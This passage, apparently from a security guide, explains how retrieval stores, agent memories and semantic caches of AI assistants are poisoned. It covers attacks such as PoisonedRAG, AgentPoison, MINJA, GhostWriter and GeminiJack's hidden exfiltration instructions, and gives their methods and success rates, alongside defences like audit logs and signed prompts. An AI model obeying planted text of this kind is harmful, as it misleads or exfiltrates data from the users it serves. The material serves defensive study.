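| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
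| CorruptRAG-AK | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

The search found the texts of all three attacks almost every time, so CorruptRAG's advantage came from the generation condition. Raising *k* from 5 to 30 put many more genuine passages beside the poisoned one but hardly changed CorruptRAG's success.

This weakness is hard to fix because a genuine notice of a higher travel limit would also state that the old figure no longer applies, and the assistant should rely on that notice.

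Later attacks use other methods to make a single text convincing. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), links pieces of supporting evidence and adds signs of authority. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a story of how the accepted answer changed and a claim that several sources agree on the new one.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, designed a test in which the model reaches the false answer only by combining the poisoned passage with a genuine one. In the expenses assistant, the attacker might add a note saying that all staff now follow the directors' travel rules. If the directors' policy sets a limit of 5,000 euros, the model will take that figure from a genuine document. The note fails Zou and colleagues' generation condition, so that condition is a useful guide for building an attack but not a strict requirement.

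### Newer models and more copies of the truth

The largest comparison is RAG Security Bench, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) present in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It has the same first author as the CorruptRAG paper. The team ran 13 attacks, some of which aim to make the chatbot refuse to answer, on five standard collections. They then made a medium and a large expansion of each collection by adding more passages that support the correct answers. These are the success rates on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot's model:

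| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Even before the expansion, PoisonedRAG did much worse here than in its original tests, which the team attributes mainly to the different language model. Its results then fall from left to right because the expansion left less room for poisoned texts. In the original collection, most searches found only one correct passage. After the expansion, correct passages filled more of the five places, and PoisonedRAG's share of those places fell from 96% to 48% and then to 19%. The poisoned texts that were still retrieved also had more contradictory evidence beside them.

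CorruptRAG's retrieval scores on the original collection are too high for a single poisoned text per question, so the benchmark must have given it several. That makes the expansions more impressive as a defence, because they worked against CorruptRAG-AS even when it had several texts. In their own paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a much smaller fall in attack success, from 97% to 80%, when they supplied additional correct knowledge. The protection probably depends on whether the extra passages push the poisoned texts out of the results or only appear beside them.

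For an operator, this means a fact stated in many documents is harder to poison than a fact stated in one. If a company's travel limit appears only in its policy, and not also in the staff handbook or a page of common questions, the original collections are the better guide to the risk, and attacks on them have high success rates. Copying the limit into more documents would make it harder to poison but would leave more places to correct when it changes.

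Returning more chunks is a weaker remedy than storing more correct ones. Zou and colleagues found that attack success fell once *k*, the number of chunks returned, exceeded the number of poisoned texts. But in the benchmark, most attacks on the original Natural Questions collection stayed effective at every *k*, because the extra chunks were mostly irrelevant and did not contradict the poisoned texts.

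Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested ten language models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0, Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All were vulnerable to poisoned passages, but Claude resisted them much better than the others, particularly when the attacker wanted a specific false answer. The leading models of late 2026 are much newer than any in these tests.

### Chunk boundaries, rewording and reranking

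In the early experiments, researchers stored each poisoned text whole and asked exactly the question the attacker had expected. Both conditions are unlikely in a working chatbot, because an attacker who hides a false passage in a long document does not control where the software splits the document, and employees ask about the approval limit in many different ways.

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks under these conditions, with three 128-token chunks and one poisoned text per question. Older attacks did much worse than originally reported. The best, AuthChain, succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. Rewording the questions reduced the older attacks' success by a further 40 to 50%.

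Their own attack recovered most of the lost success rate. They trained a small language model to write poisoned texts, rewarding it when a text worked for several wordings of the question. They also cut each draft at a random point and scored the better piece, so the model learned to write texts that would still work after a badly placed cut. These texts averaged about 31 words and succeeded on 88% of the same questions, with a drop of only 7% after rewording. Success stayed between 86% and 92% across different answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chunking and rewording, which had defeated attacks that ignored them, offer much less protection against an attacker who plans for them.

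Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, put a number on what chunking takes away. They divide the similarity score of a poisoned document's best chunk by the score of the whole document:

$$\text{signal retention}=\frac{\max_{c\in D}\,\text{sim}(q,c)}{\text{sim}(q,D)}$$

Here *D* is the poisoned document and *c* runs over its chunks. A value of 1 means that the best chunk matches the question as well as the whole document did. With chunks of 128 tokens, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. At that rate, the poisoned chunk in the expenses example would score 0.29 instead of 0.91. The hotel-rates chunk, which scored 0.66, would then take fifth place. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed to survive chunking had a median of 0.81.

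PoisonedRAG's original texts consist of a question and about 30 words, and would fit uncut into a 128-token chunk. So the loss in the PoisonedRAG figure presumably applies to poison spread through a longer document. It would not affect an attacker who uploads a short note or writes chunks directly into the database.

The two papers also disagree about reranking, in which another model reads the question with each passage and reorders the results. Nie and colleagues found that it greatly weakened many attacks, because rerankers favour coherent passages that answer the question directly. Hu and colleagues found that it had little effect, with AuthChain still succeeding 55% of the time and their own attack 78%. The results probably differ because the teams used reranking differently. Nie and colleagues' reranker picks a few chunks from a larger set, so it can drop a poisoned one. Hu and colleagues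 appear to have reordered chunks that the chatbot would read anyway, so the poisoned ones remained.

### Assistants that search more than once

An agentic assistant can search again if its first results look poor or contradict each other. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an early agent of this kind, and the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections.

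In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a much steeper fall. They tested two agent designs with four language models, and PoisonedRAG succeeded on at most 10% of questions. Their own attack succeeded on 23% to 78% by using a chain of documents. A bait document matches one of the agent's searches and suggests an unusual follow-up search that returns almost only the attacker's documents. Further documents keep the agent following this line of search, and the last one supplies the attacker's answer.

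These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the attacker's target was different. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the attacker wanted a plausible wrong fact, such as a false name or date. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the attacker wanted the agent to end with a particular harmful response, whatever the user had asked. The paper withholds that response, but a model should be far less likely to give it than to repeat a wrong travel limit. PoisonedRAG's failure in these tests is therefore little evidence of how well repeated searching protects against ordinary false facts. Even when it failed, the attack reduced the share of correct answers from 68% to 44% in one setting.

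The chained attack also requires more of the attacker, who has to see which searches the agent runs in order to write bait that matches them. Many assistants show their searches to users, so an employee could see them by asking the question.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues found two other designs that made poisoning less successful. Some systems search only when the model seems to need outside information, so poisoned documents cannot affect answers it gives without searching. This would not help with the travel limit, which the model can only learn from a document. Other systems use the earlier conversation to rewrite each question before searching, and the rewritten question may no longer match the poisoned text.

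### What counts as a successful attack

Many of these papers count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the chatbot's reply. A reply such as "one document gives 5,000 euros, but the travel policy says 500" therefore counts as a success, although it would probably lead the employee to the right figure.

Dahal and Xiong scored the same replies by string matching and by having another language model judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer. With one poisoned text per question on HotpotQA, 60 of 100 replies from Llama 3 8B contained the false answer, but only 35 were judged to endorse it, and nine were unclear. Zou and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they checked their own scoring by hand. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, string matching gave 97% and the hand check gave 92%. However, their poisoned texts usually filled all five retrieval places, so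 the model rarely had a genuine passage to compare them with. String matching is most misleading when the model receives both genuine and poisoned passages, which is also when the attack is least certain to work.

The collections in these tests are all public: Wikipedia, web pages, news and books. Better scoring would not change that. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a collection's subject as a main variable in its security, and that earlier evaluations did not. A company's documents, unlike Wikipedia, may contain many near-copies of the same policy, which makes poisoning harder, or several versions from different years, which would make it easier to believe a false claim that the limit has changed. Tests on company documents would be more useful to an operator than another attack on Natural Questions.

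### An attacker who can edit, delete and replace

*DenialRAG* (2026) calls the document collection a data-layer attack surface and says an attacker might insert or modify texts in company wikis and shared documentation. Nie and colleagues also let their attacker modify documents. But formal definitions of the problem nearly always describe additions. *PoisonedRAG* and both papers by Zhang's teams add poisoned texts to an unchanged collection, and *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines poisoning as adding crafted documents to the original ones.

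Someone with full write access has more options, and the attacks described so far leave most of them untested:

| Change to the store | Effect on the travel question | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Add a poisoned chunk | The false limit competes with the genuine one | Direct, from many tests |
| Edit the genuine chunk | The false limit takes the genuine one's place | None |
| Delete the genuine chunk | The model has no correct limit to read | Indirect |
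| Change the metadata | A false chunk appears to come from the travel policy, or to be newer | None |
| Replace the embedding | The search stops finding the genuine chunk | None |

**Editing the genuine chunk** meets both conditions with almost no work. The chunk already ranks first for the question, and replacing 500 with 5,000 should barely change its embedding, so the attacker doesn't need the copied question or a story about outdated documents. The edit can fail if the chunks overlap, because a neighbouring chunk may still contain the sentence with the original 500. And if the attacker edits only the row in the database, the correct figure will return when the software next rebuilds the chunks from the original document. Editing the original document avoids both problems.

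**Deleting the genuine chunk** may just lead the assistant to tell the employee that it doesn't know, since deletion supplies no false answer. If the attacker also adds one poisoned chunk, however, the effect is much the same as with the five poisoned chunks in the example, because 500 no longer appears in the retrieved text. Zou and colleagues measured success rates of 99% or 100% when all five passages were poisoned. Here the other passages would be genuine ones about flights and receipts, but none of them contradicts the false limit, so the success rate should be closer to those figures than to the rate of about half for one poisoned text.

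**Changing the metadata** matters if the application shows source names to the model or the employee, or ranks recent documents higher. An attacker could put the travel policy's name on a poisoned chunk and date it yesterday. The employee would then see the false limit with a citation to the travel policy, which would make it look trustworthy.

**Replacing the embedding** is the hardest of these changes to see. In the two-number example from the first section, the question was (3, 4) and the travel chunk at (4, 3) scored 0.96. If the attacker changes the stored numbers to (4, −3), the chunk scores 0, and the search ranks it as if it were about the car park. The chunk's text still matches the approved version, so a text comparison would miss the change, but recomputing the embedding from the text and comparing it with the stored one would reveal it.

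An attacker with full write access can add documents, so the published success rates are a reasonable minimum for such an attack. The main protection that the benchmark found, a store full of correct passages, would also be weaker, because the attacker could edit or delete those passages. For this reason, the claimed exposure of Lilli's 3.68 million chunks would be serious if the access included permission to change them. The lack of direct tests matters less for edits and deletions, because their effects follow closely from how retrieval works. The effects of changing metadata are harder to predict, because they depend on how each application uses source names and dates.

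### Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini

In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), RoyChowdhury and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin attacked Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's files. They added documents containing false information to the shared files, along with text that led Copilot to favour those documents over the genuine ones. This required only an ordinary employee's permissions. They also found that Copilot could reveal information from a deleted document because it had kept a temporary copy, so deleting a poisoned file may not end its influence immediately.

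GeminiJack, an attack that Noma Security published in December 2025, let an outsider steal a company's confidential material without an employee's account. It targeted Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, which could search an employee's documents, emails and calendar. The attacker shared a document, or sent an email or calendar invitation, containing hidden instructions to find confidential material and put it in the web address of an image. When an employee later made an ordinary search, the assistant might retrieve that item and follow the instructions. The employee's browser then sent the material to the attacker by trying to load the image.

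The goal was theft, so GeminiJack is closer to the indirect injections described earlier than to PoisonedRAG. But it shows that an operator can underestimate who can add documents. No one at the company had uploaded the item, which entered the searchable collection because an outsider had shared it. According to Noma, Google worked with the firm on a fix, changed how Gemini Enterprise uses its retrieval and indexing systems, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness.

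## How injected text becomes stored memory

Suppose the company gives its expenses assistant a memory, so that it can store details such as an employee's monthly flights to Lyon and preference for short answers. The application now writes to its own database, using text from conversations. An attacker with no access to that database can try to make the application store text they chose, by sending an email or publishing a web page that the assistant will read.

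### What the application saves, and who decides

Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT store a user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions such as "always respond formally", according to Microsoft (2026). When the user asks a new question, the application adds saved memories to the prompt, often after searching for them much as it searches for document chunks.

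*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four events that cause an agent to write a memory. The agent may receive an explicit instruction to remember something. It may have a standing instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems important. The application may summarize a conversation that no longer fits in the model's input. Some agents turn a finished task into a written procedure for next time. In the last three cases, the model chooses what to keep from a context that mixes the user's words with emails, web pages and tool output.

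### From a hotel's email to a wrong answer

An employee asks the assistant to summarise an email from a hotel. The email contains a false claim that the company's travel approval limit has risen to 5,000 euros. For this claim to mislead the employee a month later, the assistant must read it and save it to memory. The figure must remain in the saved version, which many systems shorten or rewrite. When the employee asks about the limit, the search must return that memory, and the model must use it instead of the travel policy, which it probably receives as well.

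Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured where such attacks fail. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna sequences of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat. During the first task, they added one malicious instruction to the result of a tool call, and then followed it through five open-source memory systems. The first column of figures is a share of sequences, and the others are shares of later tasks:

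| Memory system | Planted text saved, at least in part | Retrieved | Followed, if retrieved | Retrieved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it:

$$P(\text{task affected})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

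Mem0 is the only system in which the attack often failed at the saving step, perhaps because Mem0 uses a model to extract short facts from each session and drops the rest. Graphiti saved the instruction but seldom retrieved it. In one inspected run, the store held the planted text word for word, but the search returned brief facts that left it out. In every system, the model did not follow the instruction most of the time, even when it was in the prompt.

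An attacker can weaken that last barrier by rewriting the planted text. Yang and colleagues had another model revise the text over several rounds, using feedback from trial runs. The share of later tasks affected rose in every system, to between 9% (Graphiti) and 46% (Letta). Letta retrieved the text only a little more often than before, but the agent followed it 64% of the time instead of 24%.

An agent that follows a poisoned memory may save a record of doing so, which becomes another poisoned memory. With the rewritten text, the agent retrieved at least one of these later records in 37% to 63% of the tasks where it retrieved any poisoned memory, sometimes along with the original. Deleting only the original entry may therefore leave the instruction in place.

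A memory full of genuine material gives some protection, as a store full of correct documents does against knowledge poisoning. In another test, the agent first took in about 48 harmless conversations and then worked through longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task. The attack affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none in Letta. But because small rates add up over many tasks, 45% of the sequences with Memora still contained at least one task in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

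### AgentPoison and its trigger

The attack in Chen, Xiang and colleagues' *AgentPoison* (2024) skips the first two steps. It assumes that the attacker can already add a few records to an agent's memory or document store. The attacker also chooses a trigger, a short phrase that pulls those records into the search results whenever it appears in a question. To find one, Chen and colleagues search for the phrase *x* that solves:

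$$\min_{x}\;L_{\text{uni}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

The first loss falls as questions containing the trigger move away from ordinary questions in the embedding space, and the second falls as the triggered questions move closer to one another. λ sets the balance between the two. The constraints require that the agent is likely to take the attacker's chosen action and that the trigger phrase reads naturally. Triggered questions then land in a small, otherwise empty region of the embedding space where the poisoned records are their nearest neighbours.

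Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that searches hospital records. They report that the agents retrieved the poisoned records 82% of the time and that the full attack worked 63% of the time, although these records made up less than 0.1% of the store. Questions without the trigger were almost unaffected, which makes the attack hard to notice but also limits its reach, because somebody has to get the trigger into the user's question. An employee who asks about the travel limit in their own words would not set it off.

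### MINJA: planting memories by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send questions and read the answers. The attack's one assumption about the agent is that all its users share a single memory of past tasks. For each new question, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar past questions, along with the reasoning it used, and treats them as worked examples.

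In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the records of patient B. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent reasons from that claim, and the application saves both the question and the reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the claim each time, and the agent finds its earlier reasoning in memory and copies it. Eventually the memory contains a normal-looking question about A, paired with reasoning that leads to B's records. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves that entry and may follow it.

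Dong and colleagues tested three agents on GPT-4 and two of them also on GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced and stored the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions. Later, an average of 76.8% of other users' questions about the targeted patient, drug, product or term led to the attacker's result. This rate ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for a shopping agent.

The agents' rules for saving exchanges did little to keep injected text out of memory. Two of the agents stored every exchange. The shopping agent stored only those that satisfied the user, who during the attack was the attacker.

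The attacker's records were easier to retrieve than they would be in a busy system, because the memories began empty or with four records and the attacker supplied about a quarter of the questions. When the number of other users' questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the hospital database that had resisted best fell from 69% to 31%. But the rate stayed at 98% for the shopping agent, so a larger memory does not reliably make the attack less successful.

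### GhostWriter: planting memories by email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack on a personal assistant by someone who never uses it. The attack reaches the assistant through an email or a calendar invitation. In the paper's main example, an email reports that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

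The New Mexico State University team built 16 such scenarios and ran each five times on five memory agents, with four language models. Each agent started with memories of a simulated working week. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they retrieved it in 94% of later requests on average, though the rate fell to around 60% for some combinations of agent and weaker model. The planted memory changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average. The paper does not make quite clear whether this is a share of all tests or only of those in which the agent retrieved the memory.

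This rate is well above those for unrefined text in *MemoryDojo*, but the tests differ. Torres and colleagues followed each planted email with one request chosen to match it, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the planted instruction.

ExpeL resisted best, with rates from 28% to 63%. It stores past actions as examples to learn from, and Torres and colleagues think this makes the model less likely to treat a memory as an established fact. But ExpeL was by far the most vulnerable to ordinary injections that took effect immediately, which succeeded 92% of the time.

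When asked to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A model trained specifically to detect injections caught none of either kind.

### Eager and reluctant memories

The design of an agent's memory can greatly affect how often these attacks succeed. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 attack cases on two widely used agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model. OpenClaw wrote the malicious content to memory in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

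The type most similar to the false travel limit is a made-up fact presented as ordinary knowledge. The same multiplication gives a success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

Hermes saves memories more freely than OpenClaw and copies them into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search. In Hermes, text that may have come from a stranger's web page therefore reaches the model without a search, and it appears in the part of the prompt that carries the operator's authority.

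Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. For emails, web pages and chat messages, the team supplied the attack text in a block marked as outside data instead of having the agents fetch it. The gap between the agents is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source.

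The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that marketers can add to a website. The tools' makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These links give an attacker an advantage over a hidden line in a document, because the request arrives in the user's own input box and so has the user's authority.

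Microsoft counted 31 companies that had attempted this method, which shows that businesses find it worth trying but not that it works. Microsoft demonstrated the method with an invented website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories, but it did not report how many real users' assistants had saved a recommendation or changed their advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

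In response, Microsoft says that Copilot filters known injection patterns, separates outside content from the user's instructions, and lets users view and delete saved memories. It also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Separating outside content should do little against text that arrives as the user's message, so the filter and the list of memories matter more here, though the list helps only users who read it.

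### Cached answers

Some applications save whole answers to avoid paying for the same work twice. A semantic cache stores each answer with the embedding of its question. When a new question *q* arrives, the application compares it with the stored questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and reuses the closest one's answer if the similarity reaches a threshold θ:

$$\max_{j}\;\text{sim}(q,q_j)\ge\theta$$

Even without an attacker, an employee who asks "What is the approval limit for staff?" may receive the directors' figure of 5,000 euros, because the question is so similar to "What is the approval limit for directors?"

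An attacker can cause such a collision on purpose. They write a question that is close to the one they expect from other users but gets the answer they want from the model. The application saves that answer, and the next employee who asks about the limit gets it. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) reports a 90.6% hit rate for this kind of attack on an agent. The reused responses also led the agent to make the wrong tool calls.

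*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) considers this worse than poisoning a retrieved document, because the cache sends the stored answer straight to the user. Many attacks in the memory experiments failed at the last step, when the model received the false text but did not act on it, and a cached answer skips that step. The paper lists AWS Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba's Higress among the platforms that offer this kind of caching.

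One remedy is to check the answer as well as the question. In *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model begins a fresh answer and reuses the stored one only if the opening tokens also match it. This reduced successful attacks to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the cache's benefit. The proof covers false answers whose meaning is clearly different, so an answer that differs from the true one by a single zero could be a harder case.

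### One person's memory or everyone's

How far the damage spreads depends mostly on who reads from the store:

| Store | Who can plant text | Who gets the changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| One user's saved memories | Anyone whose email, page or link reaches that user | That user |
| A memory that all users share | Any user, and anyone whose text a user brings in | Everyone whose question retrieves it |
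| A cache that all users share | Any user | Everyone who asks a similar enough question |

GhostWriter and the "Summarize with AI" links affect one person at a time, while MINJA needs a memory that users share. Dong and colleagues call shared memory common among agents, because a larger pool of past tasks gives each user better examples. They also argue that separating users' memories would not stop MINJA, since an attacker could hijack the victim's account. That is true, but separation would still make the attack much harder, because the attacker would have to hijack an account for each victim instead of asking a few questions from their own. The attack would also lose its main attraction, which is that any user can carry it out.

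Separation does nothing against an email addressed to the victim, because the false memory then enters the right person's store by the normal route.

### Checks before saving

GhostWriter's inventors also proposed a defence, AM-Sentry, which screens each memory before the application saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In the middle of its three saving policies, a language model scores the candidate from 0 to 1 for future usefulness (*u*), reliability (*r*), how clearly its origin is known and trusted (*o*), and how much its type resembles an instruction (*t*). The application then calculates:

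$$U=0.6u+0.4r\qquad\qquad V=t\,(1-o)$$

The application saves a memory if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted sender has *t* = 1 and *o* = 0.2, so *V* is 0.8 and the application rejects it. But the policy sets *t* to 0 for a plain fact, so *V* is 0 whoever sent it. If the model rates the false travel limit as essential (*u* = 1) and completely unreliable (*r* = 0), *U* is 0.6, so the application saves it. This helps explain why the middle policy still let in at least 70% of the planted memories with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

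The strictest policy uses seven scores, including whether the content could do harm, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A second model then looks for signs that the email manipulated the first model. This policy lowered the save rate for planted memories to an average of 15% with three of the models, but only to 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. When memories were also screened at retrieval, attacks changed the agent's behaviour less than 12% of the time, or 20% with Llama. The agents did their ordinary work almost as well as before.

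Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who did not know about it. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to published injection defences and broke most of those they tried, so AM-Sentry's figures are probably too favourable. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that a screen based on content alone refused none of 360 poisoned memories.

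If a chatbot asks the user to confirm each memory, the request must show the exact text to be saved and where it came from to be useful. One attack in Dash and colleagues' tests plants an instruction that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" in the normal course of a conversation. This attack wrote to memory in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes. Even when the request shows the text and its source, an employee who doesn't know the travel limit could easily approve the wrong one.

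### Source labels and expiry

If the text of a false memory looks normal, its origin may be the only warning. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that trust scores based on content are easy to game, because a confident statement earns a high score. It takes the lower of two scores instead:

$$\text{trust}=\min(\text{trust in the source},\;\text{trust in the content})$$

A memory derived from the hotel's email can then never be trusted more than the hotel itself, however well the email is written. But the label has to survive rewriting. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how summarizing can erase the distinction between outsiders' statements and others. It proposes keeping the source in the platform's own records, where the model that writes the summary can't change it, and checking those records before the agent does anything risky.

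Labels that mark outside text as untrusted can also suppress honest text, and most outside text is honest. *Utility Under Attack* calculates that one version of source ranking subtracted 0.245 from an untrusted memory's score, while a perfect match in meaning added only 0.45. An outside memory therefore always ranked below a moderately relevant trusted one, so a hotel's genuine notice of a changed booking could be lost along with a false one. To let honest text through, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes giving a memory more authority if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorises the specific action.

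Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do harm. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a defense that lowers each memory's trust score as it ages, until the agent stops using it. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker can plant the memory just before the victim asks. That works for an attacker who can chat with the agent and time the attack well, but one who sends an email usually can't know when the employee will next ask about travel.

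The effect of expiry would also vary between systems. In Yang and colleagues' mixed task sequences, planted text lost influence over time in four of the five memory systems, even without an expiry rule. In Letta, which keeps a core set of memories in view, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. An expiry date would help most with these lasting memories, but they also include the facts a user least wants to repeat.

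## Detecting changes to prompts and settings

The system prompt and settings change rarely, and someone at the company should have approved every version. An operator can run an integrity check, which tests whether a stored item is identical to the approved version. This check doesn't work for an assistant's memories, because they change all the time and have no approved copy. Someone who cannot see the store, such as a company that rents its chatbot, can only watch the answers, which is slower and much less certain.

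### Logs, old versions and separate accounts

A database can keep an audit log, which records the commands it runs and the accounts that sent them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the pgAudit extension does this. According to AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension*, its "write" setting records commands that add, change or delete rows, and its "role" setting records changes to permissions. An operator can also restrict the log to particular tables. For the expenses assistant, a log of changes to the system-prompt and settings rows would have so few entries that somebody could read them all.

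A log entry alone doesn't show whether a change was legitimate. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends checking each change to a prompt or setting against an approval and a change record. If nobody approved a logged edit, an intruder probably made it. This check works only if logging was on before the edit, which is why Kiledjian disputed the claim that prompt edits leave no trace.

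The log also has to be protected from the intruder. pgAudit writes to PostgreSQL's ordinary log, so an intruder cannot erase entries by editing tables. Tantor Labs' *pgAudit*, a vendor's copy of the manual, explains that only a superuser (an account with every right) may change the audit settings, because the log would otherwise be pointless. If the chatbot logs in as a superuser, an intruder who takes over its account can turn the log off. An operator who copies each entry to another machine as it appears will still have the record up to the moment the log was turned off.

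Version history preserves the old text as well as the fact of the change. Microsoft's *Using Ledger in Azure SQL Database* describes a feature that saves the previous value of a row in a protected history table whenever somebody changes or deletes it. The feature, called ledger, also links the database's transactions with hashes calculated from their content. In simplified form, the hash of entry $e_i$ is:

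$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i)$$

The sign ∥ joins the two items. Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. The operator must save the newest hash outside the database, in storage that the database's attackers and privileged users cannot alter. The operator later recomputes the chain from the stored data and compares the result with the saved hash. Microsoft's *Database verification* treats a mismatch as evidence of tampering. The check works only if someone runs it, and Microsoft says many customers set up ledger tables but skip the verification.

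The verification still passes if an intruder adds a sentence to the prompt with an ordinary UPDATE through the chatbot's own account, because ledger records the UPDATE as a genuine transaction and the chain stays intact. Passing shows that nobody has falsified the history, but a person or a program still has to read it to notice the added sentence.

Separate accounts can prevent the edit in the first place. The chatbot only needs to read its prompt, so the operator can give it that right and no other:

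```
GRANT SELECT ON prompts TO chatbot;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON prompts TO prompt_editor;
```

An injection flaw in the chatbot, like the one CodeWall reported in Lilli, then cannot rewrite the prompt, because the database rejects the UPDATE. Only the tool that staff use to edit prompts logs in as `prompt_editor`, so the intruder has to break into that tool or steal an editor's password. Separate accounts also make the log easier to monitor, because the chatbot's account never has a reason to write to the prompts table and a single attempt is enough to raise an alarm. Kiledjian would also store prompts apart from everyday operational data, since prompts in a shared store are exposed to every flaw that reaches it.

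### A signed prompt, step by step

Logs and permissions depend on the database to enforce them. With a signed prompt, the application can reject altered text even if an intruder controls the whole database. For the expenses assistant, it would work like this:

1. A finance manager drafts a change to the system prompt, and a second person reads and approves the full text.
2. A signing program on a separate machine calculates the text's hash with a standard function such as SHA-256. The hash has the same length whatever the length of the text, and changing a single character produces a completely different one.
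3. The program signs the hash with a private key that the application does not hold, then stores the text and the signature in the system-prompt row.
4. When the application loads the row, it recalculates the hash from the text and checks the signature with a matching public key.
5. If the check fails, the application refuses the row and alerts the operator. It either continues with the last version that passed or stops answering.

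With *m* for the text, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public one:

$$\sigma=\text{Sign}_{sk}(H(m))\qquad\qquad\text{accept only if }\;\text{Verify}_{pk}(H(m),\sigma)=1$$

The application holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an intruder who takes over the chatbot's database account, or even reads the application's memory, cannot sign a false prompt. The intruder can still damage the row, and if the application stops answering whenever the check fails, that is an easy way to shut it down. The application can avoid this by falling back on the last version that passed the check.

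Some systems store only a hash beside the text. This protects nothing against someone who can edit the row, because SHA-256 is public and needs no key. The table uses invented, shortened hashes:

| State of the row | Stored hash | Hash of the stored text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved text | 7c1e | 7c1e | Accepted |
| Intruder adds the false limit | 7c1e | b903 | Refused |
| Intruder adds the false limit and replaces the hash | b903 | b903 | Accepted |

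If a prompt's hash is stored in the same database as the prompt, an intruder who changes the prompt can replace the hash by setting one more field in the same UPDATE. The hash can still detect accidents, such as a half-finished save. It can also detect tampering if the operator keeps the approved copy of the hash on a machine the intruder can't write to.

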